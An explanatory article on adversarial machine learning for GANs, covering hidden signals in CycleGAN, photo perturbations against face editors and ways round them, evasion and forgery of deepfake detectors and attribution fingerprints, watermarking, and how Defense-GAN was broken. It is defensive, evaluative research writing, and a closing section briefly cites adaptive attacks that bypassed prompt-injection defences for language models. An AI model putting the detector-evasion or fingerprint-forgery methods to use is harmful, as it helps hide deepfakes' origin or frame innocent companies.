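Some image-to-image GANs are much easier to attack because their training teaches them to respond to tiny details. CycleGAN learns to translate between two kinds of picture, such as aerial photographs and maps, without matched pairs. It trains one generator in each direction and penalises them if a photograph does not survive the round trip:

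$$\lVert G_{\text{photo}}(G_{\text{map}}(x)) - x \rVert$$

The penalty is meant to keep the map faithful to the photograph. But a map does not show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so many photographs should give the same map, and no method could recover the original photograph exactly using only what a map normally shows.

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) found that CycleGAN could rebuild a photograph from a map, including details that were not visible in the map. In one example, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared in the rebuilt photograph, although the map showed the roof as plain grey. The map contained a faint, fine-grained signal that encoded the missing details. Nobody had designed this signal, but it reduced the round-trip penalty and the discriminator did not detect it.

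Chu and colleagues added random noise to the maps to learn more about the signal. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256 damaged the rebuilt photographs nearly as much as stronger noise did, and JPEG compression also destroyed them. Smooth noise, which changes neighbouring pixels together, had little effect. Most of the information must therefore be in the differences between neighbouring pixels.

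An attacker can add the same kind of hidden signal. Chu and colleagues adjusted an arbitrary map until the second generator turned it into an aerial photograph of their choice, and the altered map looked identical to the original. The necessary changes became smaller as training went on, which suggests that the second generator was learning to amplify faint signals. The hidden signal could also leak information, since a published map may contain details of the photograph it was generated from. Saving the map as a JPEG should remove most of those details.

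*Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) tested two changes to training. The first added random noise to the map before the second generator received it, which makes a faint signal unreliable. The second added a discriminator that received the original photograph and the rebuilt one in random order and had to guess which was which. Because both images show the same scene, this discriminator could detect differences that an ordinary one would miss.

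Bashkirova and colleagues measured how much a model relied on the hidden signal by replacing every colour in the generated map with the nearest colour that real maps use. This removes the signal but keeps the map, so the increase in reconstruction error shows how much the signal contributed. They also measured how strongly added noise changed the rebuilt picture. Lower values are better for both measures. The game frames are scenes from a video game that CycleGAN translated into maps of roads, cars and other objects.

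| Training method | Game frames: reliance on signal | Sensitivity to noise | Aerial photographs: reliance on signal | Sensitivity to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CycleGAN | 27.4 | 446.9 | 21.8 | 251.2 |
| With added noise | 9.2 | 94.2 | 12.3 | 222.2 |
| With extra discriminator | 11.4 | 212.6 | 7.5 | 235.4 |

Both changes reduced the hidden signal and slightly improved the translations. But in three of the four defended models in the table, Bashkirova and colleagues also gave the round-trip penalty less weight, which by itself would reduce the incentive to hide information. The exception is the model trained with noise on aerial photographs, where reliance on the signal fell by almost half but sensitivity to noise hardly changed.

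The tests of both methods used only random noise. A perturbation calculated by an attacker can do far more damage than random noise of the same size, so these results do not show that either method would stop Chu and colleagues' attack.

### Protecting photographs from face editors

People may alter their own photographs to protect themselves from GANs that edit faces. *Disrupting Deepfakes* (Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff, 2020) proposed that people add a perturbation to their photographs before posting them. If someone later tries to change the face with a GAN, the result should be too damaged for anyone to believe. Artists use a similar idea against diffusion models.

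Ruiz and colleagues tested StarGAN, which changes hair colour, gender and age; GANimation, which changes facial expressions; and two models for other kinds of picture. They counted an output as disrupted if its mean squared difference from the normal output was at least 0.05, a level at which the damage is very noticeable. The models scale colour values to between −1 and 1, so an ε of 0.05 allows a change of about 6 brightness levels out of 255.

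| Model | Task | ε | Disrupted after 1 step | Disrupted after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | Hair colour, gender, age | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| GANimation | Facial expressions | 0.05 | 0% | 34.9% |
| GANimation | Facial expressions | 0.1 | 1.5% | 93.9% |
| pix2pixHD | Labelled outlines of street scenes to photographs | 0.05 | 96% | 100% |
| CycleGAN | Zebras to horses | 0.05 | 21% | 100% |
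| CycleGAN | Photographs to Monet paintings | 0.05 | 22% | 100% |

GANimation was the hardest to disrupt, perhaps because it redraws only selected parts of the face and copies the rest from the original. Doubling ε largely overcame this, but made the change to the photograph more visible.

A person who posts a photograph does not know which edit someone will try. GANimation can make 80 different facial movements, and a perturbation calculated for the wrong one disrupted only 45.7% of outputs. Ruiz and colleagues raised this to 75.6% by switching to a different movement at each step of the calculation. They also made a version of the perturbation that leaves the output looking like the original photograph.

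These tests assume that the person has the editor's weights, which is plausible for a public model but not for a private one. Each test covered only 50 or 100 pictures, and Ruiz and colleagues did not test whether a perturbation made for one model works on another.

### How an editor can get round the protection

Someone who wants to edit a protected photograph can blur it slightly first, because blurring averages out fine-grained changes. The GAN's developer can also use adversarial training, training the GAN on perturbed pictures so that it learns to ignore the perturbations. Ruiz and colleagues tried this with the generator alone and with both the generator and the discriminator. The table shows the results for StarGAN against a ten-step perturbation with an ε of 0.05, calculated by someone who knew about the defence.

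| Defence used by the editor | Outputs disrupted | Mean squared change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.981 |
| Blur | 89.2% | 0.133 |
| Adversarial training, generator only | 95.2% | 0.186 |
| Adversarial training, both networks | 87.6% | 0.136 |
| Adversarial training of both networks, and blur | 37.2% | 0.062 |

Blur and adversarial training each reduced the damage by at least 80% when used alone, but most outputs were still just bad enough to count as disrupted, so the share of disrupted outputs makes each method look nearly useless. Together, the two methods brought the average damage close to the threshold for disruption, and almost two thirds of the edits succeeded.

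Blur works much better when the person protecting the photograph does not expect it. Even a weak blur can then make the perturbation useless while leaving the edited face sharp enough to use. To counter this, Ruiz and colleagues calculated the perturbation against several kinds and strengths of blur in turn. The resulting perturbation resisted a wide range of blurs, even when the protector did not know which one the editor would use. An older method, which averages over all the blurs at every step, worked about as well but took many times longer.

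*MagDR* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2021) first checks whether a photograph is protected and then tries to repair it, whereas blur treats every photograph alike. It looks for damage outside the part of the face that the edit should change. It also processes the photograph in several mild ways and compares the edited results. These results are similar for an ordinary photograph but vary widely for a protected one, because the perturbation depends on exact pixel values.

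If the system detects a perturbation, it tries different sequences of image-processing steps on each part of the face and keeps those that make the output look most normal. Chen and colleagues tested it with CycleGAN, StarGAN and GANimation, and reported that it removed the effect of the perturbation in most cases, even when the person protecting the photograph knew the system's settings.

A person has to choose the perturbation before posting the photograph and cannot change it in copies that others have already saved, whereas an editor can wait for a better model or repair method and try again. Protection that works against every editing model available today may therefore fail later on the same photograph. The success rates above come from models that are already more than six years old.

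Some editors use a noise-driven GAN trained on faces instead of feeding the photograph to an image-to-image GAN. They search for a latent code that reproduces the photograph, then change the code to add a smile or remove glasses. Pasquini and colleagues used the same kind of search, but their target was a shoe instead of a face. *UnGANable* (2023) perturbs the photograph to mislead the editor's search, so that it finds a code for a different-looking face.

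Protecting a photograph with a perturbation should be hardest when the editor searches for a code by comparing pixels, because the protected photograph looks almost the same as the original and a code that fits one will nearly fit the other. A perturbation has more influence when the editor uses an encoder to guess the code, because the encoder takes the photograph as its input and can be misled like the encoder in a VAE-GAN.

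## Can generated images be traced when someone hides their origin?

Investigators can often trace an image to the GAN that made it if nobody has tried to hide its origin. When someone has, most published methods fail, and some can identify the wrong model. A company can attach a signed record of origin to an image file, but editing or reposting the image can easily remove it, so investigators also look for evidence in the pixels.

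Detection means telling generated images from real ones, and attribution means identifying the model that made an image. Both usually rely on traces that a model leaves by accident. A developer can also plant a mark and later read it from the images. An attack may defeat detection, attribution or the planted mark without defeating the other two. For example, an altered image may no longer show which GAN made it but still be easy to recognise as generated.

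### Why GANs leave traces

A typical GAN builds a picture by enlarging a small grid several times. Suppose one row of the grid holds the brightness values 5, 5, 5. To enlarge it, the generator can put zeros between them, giving 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, and then apply a filter that adds half of each neighbour to every value. The zeros become 5 and the row is even again. But the generator learns its filters from data, and if the learned filter adds 0.48 of each neighbour instead of half, the row becomes 5, 4.8, 5, 4.8, 5. Nobody would notice this ripple in one picture, but it repeats every two pixels in every picture the generator makes. Similar errors in earlier enlargements repeat every four or eight pixels.

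A Fourier transform splits a picture into waves of different frequencies, so regular ripples show up as sharp peaks. *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (2022) reports strong peaks for every GAN examined, after averaging the traces in 1,000 images from each.

A GAN's exact fingerprint depends on its weights as well as its design. In *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018) found that changing the design, the training data or just the random start of training gave a GAN its own fingerprint. They pointed out that a different random start leads to different weights, even when the resulting GANs make equally good pictures. The design can also have a strong influence. According to *Learning to Disentangle GAN Fingerprint for Fake Image Attribution* (2021), the typical StyleGAN2 fingerprint appeared at one step in the development from StyleGAN,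 when the generator and discriminator got a new structure.

### Finding the fingerprint

Tiny manufacturing flaws in a camera's sensor leave a faint pattern in all its photographs, which investigators use to identify the camera. Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, applied the same method to GANs. They smoothed each image $X_i$ with a noise-removing filter $f$ and subtracted the result from the original, which removes most of the visible content. They assumed that the remainder, called the residual, has two parts:

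$$R_i = X_i - f(X_i) = F + W_i$$

The fingerprint $F$ is the same in every image from that GAN, and $W_i$ is random. Averaging the residuals of $N$ images keeps $F$ and shrinks the random part by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$. With 512 images, the random part falls to about 1/23 of its size in a single image.

The test for a new image is the correlation between its residual and the stored fingerprint, which is near zero when the two patterns are unrelated. The first experiment used a CycleGAN that turns oranges into apples and a ProGAN that generates kitchens. The AUC for separating images with the right fingerprint from images with the wrong one was 0.990 for one GAN and 0.998 for the other.

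In a larger test with 20 sets of GAN images and photographs from two cameras, Marra and colleagues traced 90.3% of the images to the correct source, whereas guessing among the 22 sources would give 4.5%. Accuracy was lower mainly for two sets from StarGAN, which uses the same weights for several kinds of edit. Light JPEG compression lowered the overall accuracy only to 90.1%, but this is weak evidence of how well the method would work against an attacker who deliberately hides the fingerprint.

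The formula, a fixed pattern plus random noise, is also a simplification. Klier and Baier (2026) found in *Boon or Bane* that the noise in AI-generated images is not predominantly additive.

Yu and colleagues trained a classifier to find the fingerprints instead of defining them with a filter. It identified whether an image was a real photograph or came from one of four GANs, after training on 100,000 images from each source. The classifier turns an image into 512 numbers and compares them with a learned list of 512 weights for each source. An investigator can train it on images collected from each service, without seeing any GAN's weights.

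Yao and Juarez (2025) report in *Smudged Fingerprints* that this approach is up to 98% accurate. Yu and colleagues reported that further training made the classifier resistant to noise, blur, cropping, compression and changes in lighting, but none of these changes was designed to fool it.

### Making a generated image pass as real

To be useful, a detector must recognise images from GANs other than the one it was trained on. *Methods and Trends in Detecting Generated Images* (Mahara and Rishe, 2025) describes a 2020 detector by Wang and colleagues. Its training set had 720,000 images, half real and half from ProGAN, and the researchers blurred or compressed some of them. The detector could then recognise images from other GANs, including StyleGAN, BigGAN and CycleGAN.

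Carlini and Farid attacked a detector of this kind in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (2020). With white-box access, they lowered its AUC from 0.95 to 0.0005 by changing only the lowest bit of pixel values, which is one brightness level out of 256. With no access to the detector, they lowered it to 0.22. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate the altered fakes as more real than genuine photographs. Reversing its output would not help, because unaltered fakes would then pass as real.

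Other detectors count how often each pair of brightness values appears side by side. Yao and Juarez cite an attack that adjusts these counts to resemble those of real pictures. The attack, which again had white-box access, reduced detection accuracy on CycleGAN images from more than 99% to nearly zero.

In *Misleading Deep-Fake Detection with GAN Fingerprints*, Wesselkamp, Rieck and colleagues (2022) directly removed the traces that GANs leave in images, for example by suppressing the peaks in an image's frequency spectrum. An attacker using this method needs to know what the traces look like but does not need the detector. According to Yao and Juarez, such attacks lowered the accuracy of a frequency-based detector by 50–80% on images from ProGAN and StyleGAN.

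### Removing a fingerprint or forging another

Yao and Juarez tested 14 attribution methods on faces from 12 generators: six GANs, three diffusion models and three variational autoencoders. A removal attack succeeds if the method attributes the image to any wrong generator, while a forgery succeeds only if the method attributes it to the one the attacker chose. The researchers limited the changes so that altered images looked the same as the originals.

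The researchers considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. An attacker with full access has the whole attribution system. One who knows only the list of candidate generators can collect images from each, train a substitute classifier on them, and attack it in the hope that the same attack works on the real system. An attacker who has neither the system nor the list can try everyday edits, such as shrinking a picture to 90% of its size and enlarging it again.

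The table shows six of the methods. The attack figures cover only images that each method attributed correctly before the attack, and the full-access columns give the best result among the white-box attacks.

| What the method examines | Correct before attack | Removal: full access | Removal: candidates known | Removal: resizing only | Forgery: full access | Forgery: candidates known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
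| Features learned by a network | 98.5% | 100% | 78.2% | 49.0% | 99.6% | 5.7% |
| Frequencies in small blocks | 94.9% | 100% | 92.7% | 81.2% | 98.9% | 14.0% |
| Differences from real images in frequency | 84.2% | 31.1% | 70.6% | 68.6% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| How quickly high frequencies fade | 79.0% | 99.1% | 99.8% | 98.6% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Noise residuals, as in Marra and colleagues' method | 66.7% | 100% | 9.6% | 5.0% | 97.9% | 0.5% |
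| Differences from real images in pixel values | 63.8% | 91.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 16.4% | 0.0% |

The most accurate method failed completely against a removal attack when the attacker had full access, and resizing alone defeated it about half the time. The last two methods held up well against attackers without full access, but they misattributed about a third of images before any attack. Marra and colleagues' method was less accurate here than in its original test, perhaps because all 12 generators made the same kind of picture.

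For the third method in the table, attackers with full access did worse than attackers who knew only the candidates. Yao and Juarez could not calculate the method's gradients directly, so they trained a network to imitate it, but the network did this poorly. Someone with full access could also use the attack that requires knowing only the candidates, so the method is weaker than the 31.1% suggests.

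In the University of Edinburgh's *Deepfake detection techniques vulnerable to attack, study finds*, Yao called the success of simple edits a wake-up call, because many methods might fail as soon as someone shares or edits an image. An ordinary user who resizes a picture before posting it could accidentally destroy the evidence of its origin.

### Why forgery does a different harm

Removal protects whoever made the image, whereas forgery can cast suspicion on a company whose model didn't make it. An investigator can reduce the harm from removal by not naming a source when the match is weak, because removal usually leaves a low-confidence match to some other model. This precaution is less useful against forgery, where the attacker aims for a confident match to a chosen model.

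Even a low success rate can be enough for a false accusation. At 5.7%, an attacker who altered 100 images would produce about six that were traced to the chosen company. Because forgery is possible, a guilty company can also claim that someone else copied its fingerprint.

Forgery was harder than removal in these tests partly because there were 12 candidate sources. A removal attack succeeded if the image was attributed to any of the 11 wrong sources, but a forgery had to get it attributed to a specific one. With only two candidates, the attacks would be the same, because an image no longer attributed to one source would be attributed to the other. Yao and Juarez also found that GAN fingerprints tended to be easier to remove and harder to forge than those of diffusion models and variational autoencoders.

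### Retraining the attribution model

The owner of an attribution model can retrain it on attacked images so that it learns to ignore the attacker's changes. This worked well against *TraceEvader* (2024), an attack that alters a picture's fine detail and slightly blurs the rest, and needs no knowledge of the attribution model. In tests reported in *Untraceable DeepFakes via Traceable Fingerprint Elimination* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), retraining cut the attack's success rate from 98.28% to 25.10%.

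Lai and colleagues argued that TraceEvader fails because it adds a disturbance on top of the fingerprint without removing it. Their attack multiplies the pixel values instead. They add artificial traces to real photographs and train a network to remove them. The attacker needs no access to the attribution model and no generated images for training. The attack succeeded 97.08% of the time on average across six attribution models and nine generators, and more than 72.39% of the time against defended models.

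The results are more convincing than the theory behind them. Multiplying an image $x$ by a set of factors $W$, one for each pixel value, is the same as adding something to it:

$$x \odot W = x + x \odot (W - 1)$$

Lai and colleagues point out that the fingerprint $f$ becomes $f \odot W$, where $\odot$ multiplies each value in $f$ by the matching value in $W$. The result differs from $f$, but it may still be recognisable. If every factor in $W$ were 0.98, 98% of the fingerprint would remain. The choice between adding and multiplying therefore cannot determine whether a fingerprint survives. A likelier reason for the attack's success is that the network learned what generator traces look like and removed them.

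Lai and colleagues also claim that reversing the attack would take too much computing, because the defender would have to invert a huge matrix. But undoing this kind of multiplication takes only one division per pixel value, as long as no factor is zero. The hard part for the defender is finding the factors. Lai and colleagues report that defenders could not attribute images reliably even when they could learn from both the original and attacked versions, which is better evidence that the attack is hard to reverse.

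### Keeping part of the test secret

In *SPRINT*, Yao and Juarez (2025) tried to stop attackers from copying the attribution system. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 colour values. For each candidate generator, the investigator uses a secret key to select 32 of these values and trains a separate network to predict them from the picture. The network receives the whole picture but has to compress it heavily, so it relies on regularities in that generator's images and predicts less accurately for pictures from other sources.

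For a new image $x$, the investigator calculates each network's average squared error:

$$e_j(x) = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{s \in S_j}\left(\hat{x}_s - x_s\right)^2$$

$S_j$ is the secret set for generator $j$, $x_s$ is the actual value at position $s$, and $\hat{x}_s$ is the predicted value. The investigator attributes the image to the generator with the lowest error. An attacker can know all of this except the key. There are about $10^{134}$ possible sets of 32 positions, and a random guess will usually have no positions in common with the real set.

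On the same 12 generators, SPRINT attributed 99.17% of images correctly. Attackers who built substitute systems with guessed keys removed the fingerprint in 0.54% of cases and forged another in 0.10%. Those who trained an ordinary classifier on the images removed it in 1.02% and forged one in 0.19%. None of the everyday edits succeeded more than 1.24% of the time. Accuracy was 98.83% on six versions of StyleGAN2 that differed only in how much training data they had and how the developers had varied it.

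The protection depends heavily on the key. Yao and Juarez revealed part of the secret to the attacker and repeated the white-box test:

| Secret positions revealed | Removal | Forgery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 32 | 0.54% | 0.10% |
| 8 of 32 | 1.20% | 0.18% |
| 16 of 32 | 16.42% | 3.18% |
| 24 of 32 | 28.62% | 5.50% |
| 32 of 32 | 68.90% | 36.88% |

Yao and Juarez also tried hiding part of an older method, the one that examines frequencies in small blocks. Attackers still removed the fingerprint 76% of the time when about half of the method's 63 measurements were hidden, and Yao and Juarez concluded that hiding measurements is not enough. But accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 93.57% to 77.09%. Hiding measurements from an attacker should not affect accuracy if the investigator still uses them all, so the test may have weakened the method in some other way.

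The attackers in these tests could not submit altered pictures to SPRINT and see its answers. A public website that checks images would let them do this, and they could keep changing a picture until the answer changed. Keeping the key secret also makes the evidence harder to challenge, because an accused company cannot repeat the test without it. The investigator could reveal the key to a court's expert and then train new networks with another key.

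An investigator choosing from a fixed list of candidates will name one of them even if the image came from a model that is not on the list. In another form of SPRINT, the investigator checks one claimed source and can reject it. With the six versions of StyleGAN2, this method accepted 95.0% of images from the claimed version and 2.2% of images from the others. If only 10 of 1,010 images came from the claimed version, it would accept about 10 images from that version and 22 from the others. Yao and Juarez did not test this form of SPRINT on altered images.

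### Planting a mark on purpose

A developer can make a GAN's images traceable by giving them a stronger signal than the one GANs leave by accident. In *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models* (2021), Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues hid a string of bits in every training image. A GAN trained on those images reproduced the string in its output, where a decoding network could read it. The generator learns the mark the same way it would learn poison present in every training image.

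The decoder rarely has to recover every bit. Suppose the mark has 32 bits and the developer accepts an image if at least 28 of them match. An unmarked image that gives random bits would match a given mark about once in 100,000 times. But if the developer compares the image with the marks of 1,000 customers, the chance that at least one matches rises to about 1%. A developer with many customers therefore needs a longer mark or a stricter threshold.

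Marking the training data requires training the GAN from scratch. In *PTW*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) proposed pivotal tuning watermarking for generators that are already trained. The developer keeps a fixed copy of the generator and fine-tunes another to produce nearly the same images, but with a message that the decoder can read. This is about a thousand times faster than watermarking from scratch and needs no training data.

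Lukas and Kerschbaum also attacked their own method and found that an attacker with the generator's weights and only 200 unmarked images could remove the watermark. Planted marks therefore suit a service that keeps its weights private better than a model that anyone can download. People can also choose a model that never had a mark, and then investigators must rely on accidental traces.

Some developers put a different mark in each customer's copy of a model to find out who leaks it. Two customers can defeat this by averaging the weights of their copies. The combined model still makes good pictures, but its mark may match neither customer, or may even point to a third. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that ruins the combined model.

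They rearrange, rescale and reverse the signs of some weights differently for each customer, without changing the output of any copy. For example, one copy might multiply a signal by 2 and then by 3, while another multiplies it by −2 and then by −3. Both multiply the signal by 6, but averaging the two copies makes both weights zero, so the combined model loses the signal. Sign reversals that cancel out protect the owner here, although they were a weakness in Ong and colleagues' signature.

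Fei and colleagues built this defence for diffusion models. When two customers averaged their copies of Stable Diffusion 2, the FID rose from 23 to 79. The decoder read the marks in ordinary output with more than 99.5% accuracy. The protection fails if the customers undo the changes before averaging the weights, for instance by matching the signs in the two copies.

A service that runs an image-to-image GAN can also put the mark in the input picture. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics*, add a faint signal to the customer's picture before giving it to Pix2Pix or CycleGAN. A decoder reconstructs the customer's picture from the output. The service then runs the reconstruction through the GAN and accepts the image as its own if the new output closely matches the original output.

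This method leaves the GAN unchanged and shows both which picture the output came from and which service made it. But a thief who obtains the generator can skip the step that adds the signal. The signals Chu and colleagues found in CycleGAN's maps also carried details of the input picture, but JPEG compression destroyed them. A service would therefore need to check that its own signal survives ordinary sharing.

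## Why is it hard to show that a defence works?

The people who propose a defence usually test it themselves, against existing attacks. If those attacks fail, the defence may be strong, or the attacks may have been poorly suited to breaking it. Defense-GAN, which uses a GAN to protect a classifier, is an example of this difficulty. Its inventors tested it against attackers with full white-box access and still greatly overestimated its protection.

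### How Defense-GAN cleans a picture

An attacker can make a classifier misread a picture by adding a small adversarial perturbation. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, proposed replacing each picture with the nearest one that a GAN can produce. They train the GAN on clean pictures. For each new picture $x$, they search for the latent code

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert G(z) - x \rVert^2$$

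and give the classifier $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$. The generator has learned to draw ordinary digits, so it should reproduce the digit and leave out the perturbation.

The search starts from a random code and improves it in 200 small steps. It can get stuck at a poor match, so the program runs it from ten random starts. One classifier's accuracy on clean digits processed this way rose from 70% with 100 steps and a single start to 99.7% with 20 starts.

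Samangouei and colleagues tested four classifiers on MNIST's handwritten digits. Their white-box attacker knew the weights of the classifier and the GAN, as well as the random starting points. The one-step attack changes each pixel by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. The Carlini-Wagner attack takes many steps and searches for a small change that fools the classifier. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the four classifiers, which scored 96.2–99.7% without an attack. MagNet, an earlier defence, cleans pictures with an autoencoder.

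| Attack | No defence | Defense-GAN | MagNet | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 2.2–33.1% | 95.6–98.9% | 8.2–19.1% | 6.0–78.6% |
| Small random change, then one step | 1.7–17.9% | 94.4–98.8% | 9.1–17.1% | 13.8–90.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3.2–14.1% | 91.6–98.9% | 2.1–3.8% | 1.0–28.0% |

Defense-GAN seemed to solve the problem for digits but did less well on celebrity faces, where the Carlini-Wagner attack lowered accuracy at recognising gender from about 95% to 75–82%.

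Samangouei and colleagues had a reason to expect this success. To calculate how a pixel affects the classifier's answer, an attacker has to trace its effect through all 200 steps of the search. They argued that this becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. In one test, lengthening the search from 25 steps to 200 raised a classifier's accuracy under the one-step attack from 94.7% to 98.8%.

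### Warning signs in the results

In the Defense-GAN tests, white-box attacks did less damage than black-box attacks. They should do at least as much, because a white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can. The black-box attacker trained a substitute classifier, ran the one-step attack on it and used the resulting pictures against the real system. This lowered the first classifier's accuracy to 91–93%, while the white-box version of the same attack lowered it only to 98.8%. The other three classifiers showed the same pattern.

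The Carlini-Wagner results were also suspicious. That attack is designed to keep changes small but sets no fixed limit on their size, and an attacker with no limit could turn a 3 into a 7. If the attack still fails on more than 90% of digits, its search has probably got stuck before finding a change that works.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists both patterns as signs of obfuscated gradients, where a defence disrupts the usual way of calculating an attack but leaves the underlying weakness in place. The paper also treats a defence as suspect if one-step attacks beat many-step ones, if random guesses succeed where a calculated attack fails, or if allowing larger changes doesn't help the attacker.

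### Getting round the search

Athalye and colleagues avoided tracing the search by looking for adversarial pictures among those that the generator can already produce:

$$\min_z \left[\lVert G(z) - x \rVert^2 + c\,\ell(G(z))\right]$$

The first term keeps the picture close to the original, $\ell$ is low when the classifier misclassifies the picture, and $c$ sets the balance between them. The attacker needs gradients only through the generator and the classifier. The calculation took 50,000 steps and less than a minute per picture.

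One attack succeeded every time against an ideal version of Defense-GAN that always finds the nearest picture the generator can produce. The attack used pictures that the generator can already produce, so an ideal search returns them unchanged.

The average perturbation size was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier. Size here is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, divided by the number of pixels. A digit image has 784 pixels, so a size of 0.0027 corresponds to a change of about 0.08 per pixel if spread evenly. The one-step attack, which changes each pixel by 0.3, has a size of about 0.0107, about four times as large.

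The real Defense-GAN often resisted these pictures because its search is imperfect. It tends to end at a slightly different picture, and the difference can undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues therefore used another method against the real system, called backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the full search to get the cleaned picture $g(x)$, but calculates the gradient as if the search had changed nothing:

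$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

Here $f$ is the classifier. The approximation is reasonable because the cleaned picture closely resembles the input. Each step goes in a slightly wrong direction, but the errors largely cancel out over many steps.

An attack on Defense-GAN reduced accuracy to 55% with perturbations no larger than 0.0051. The paper's main text gives the attack's success rate as 45%, and its appendix also mentions 50%. Defense-GAN still gave some protection, but the digits that were still classified correctly have only been shown to resist this one attack.

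### Why a better GAN would not repair it

Defense-GAN relied partly on a gradient that is hard to compute. But the classifier's answer still depends on the input's pixels, so changing them in some direction helps the attack, and a rough estimate of that direction was enough. Athalye and colleagues similarly argue that a defence that takes ten seconds of computing to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second, if both fail under equally small changes.

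The other weakness, which would remain even with a perfect search, is that the GAN has learned what digits look like but not where the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose someone gradually changes a latent code that produces a 4 into one that produces a 9. Unless the classifier's answer changes at exactly the point where people start to see a 9, it will get the pictures between those two points wrong, and the generator can produce all of them. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) similarly warns that adversarial pictures made by a generative model may defeat Defense-GAN, because they contain no separate perturbation to remove.

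Improving the search could even weaken the defence by bringing the system closer to the ideal version, which failed every time. The original tests provide suggestive evidence of this. Under a black-box attack, one classifier's accuracy rose from 79.6% with 25 search steps to 93.3% with 400, then fell to 90.8% with 1,600. Samangouei and colleagues attributed the fall to the long search also reproducing some of the perturbation.

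### The attacker moves last

A defender claims that no attack within the threat model will succeed, and a single successful attack refutes the claim. The attacker can usually also read a description of the defence before attacking it.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one leading conference whose inventors claimed white-box protection but offered no mathematical proof. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, in part. The attacks cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, which also cleans pictures with a generative model, from a claimed 46% to 9%. Another defence resized and padded each picture at random, and its inventors had called a stronger attack "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

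The remaining two defences used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce either one's accuracy below the claimed level, though the claims were modest. The better of the two kept 47% accuracy on small photographs under attack.

An adaptive attack is one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works. If the defender then changes the design, the old test no longer counts and the attacker gets to try again.

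A fair test also combines attacks. Suppose attack A fools a classifier on pictures 1 to 40 out of 100, and attack B on pictures 31 to 60. The better attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 60 pictures and leaves only 40%. In general, with $s_{a,i}$ equal to 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on picture $i$ and 0 otherwise,

$$\max_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{a,i} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_a s_{a,i}$$

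The right-hand side is the one that a defender should report, because a real attacker can choose a different method for each picture.

### What counts as an adaptive test?

Recent work on testing defences mostly concerns language models, where the same mistake has returned. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that many academic evaluations still use attacks that take no account of the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 recent defences. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although the original evaluations had reported rates near zero for the majority.

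Attacks described as "adaptive" vary widely in effort. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker knows how the defence makes its decisions, but cannot access its weights and gets at most ten rounds of queries. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps in most of their attacks. A defence that withstands ten attempts may fail after a thousand, so a report should state the number of attempts as well as what the attacker knows.

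The attack used to test a defence may also be a poor measure of its strength. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) argues that researchers often test attack algorithms badly, and that a weak attack can invalidate any certificate of robustness. It presents AttackBench, a common protocol for finding the attack implementations that best expose a model's weaknesses.

Testing a defence, even against a strong attack, doesn't show how often it blocks legitimate use. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that most evaluations omit this measurement, and calls a defence that stops 95% of attacks impractical if it also flags 40% of normal behaviour. A service that filtered latent codes at those rates would reject 400 of every 1,000 legitimate requests.

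With GANs, somebody also has to decide when a generated picture counts as a failure, whereas a classifier's answer is either right or wrong. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that generative models make both attacks and defences harder to evaluate, using language models as their main example. The same difficulty arose in Ruiz and colleagues' tests of protected photographs, where blur looked nearly useless by one measure and fairly effective by another.

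GANs are easier to test than language models in one respect. Rando and colleagues point out that a language model's training data may span much of the internet, with no clear line between records that were in it and those that were not. A GAN for medical tables has a definite list of training records, so a tester can hold some back and run a proper membership test.

Many GAN defences have never been tested against attacks designed to defeat them. Examples include FedDetect and the changes that Bashkirova and colleagues made to CycleGAN's training. Yao and Juarez tested SPRINT much more rigorously, but not against attackers who could submit pictures and learn from the answers.

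### What can a count of papers show?

Mohus and Li surveyed 86 papers on unsupervised learning, 42 of which covered GANs. A third of the GAN papers studied membership inference, model extraction and similar attacks, 14% studied poisoning, and 10% studied adversarial examples. Another 45% proposed privacy protection without naming a particular attack. Differential privacy made up 72% of the GAN defences, and they concluded that the field noticeably lacks other general defences.

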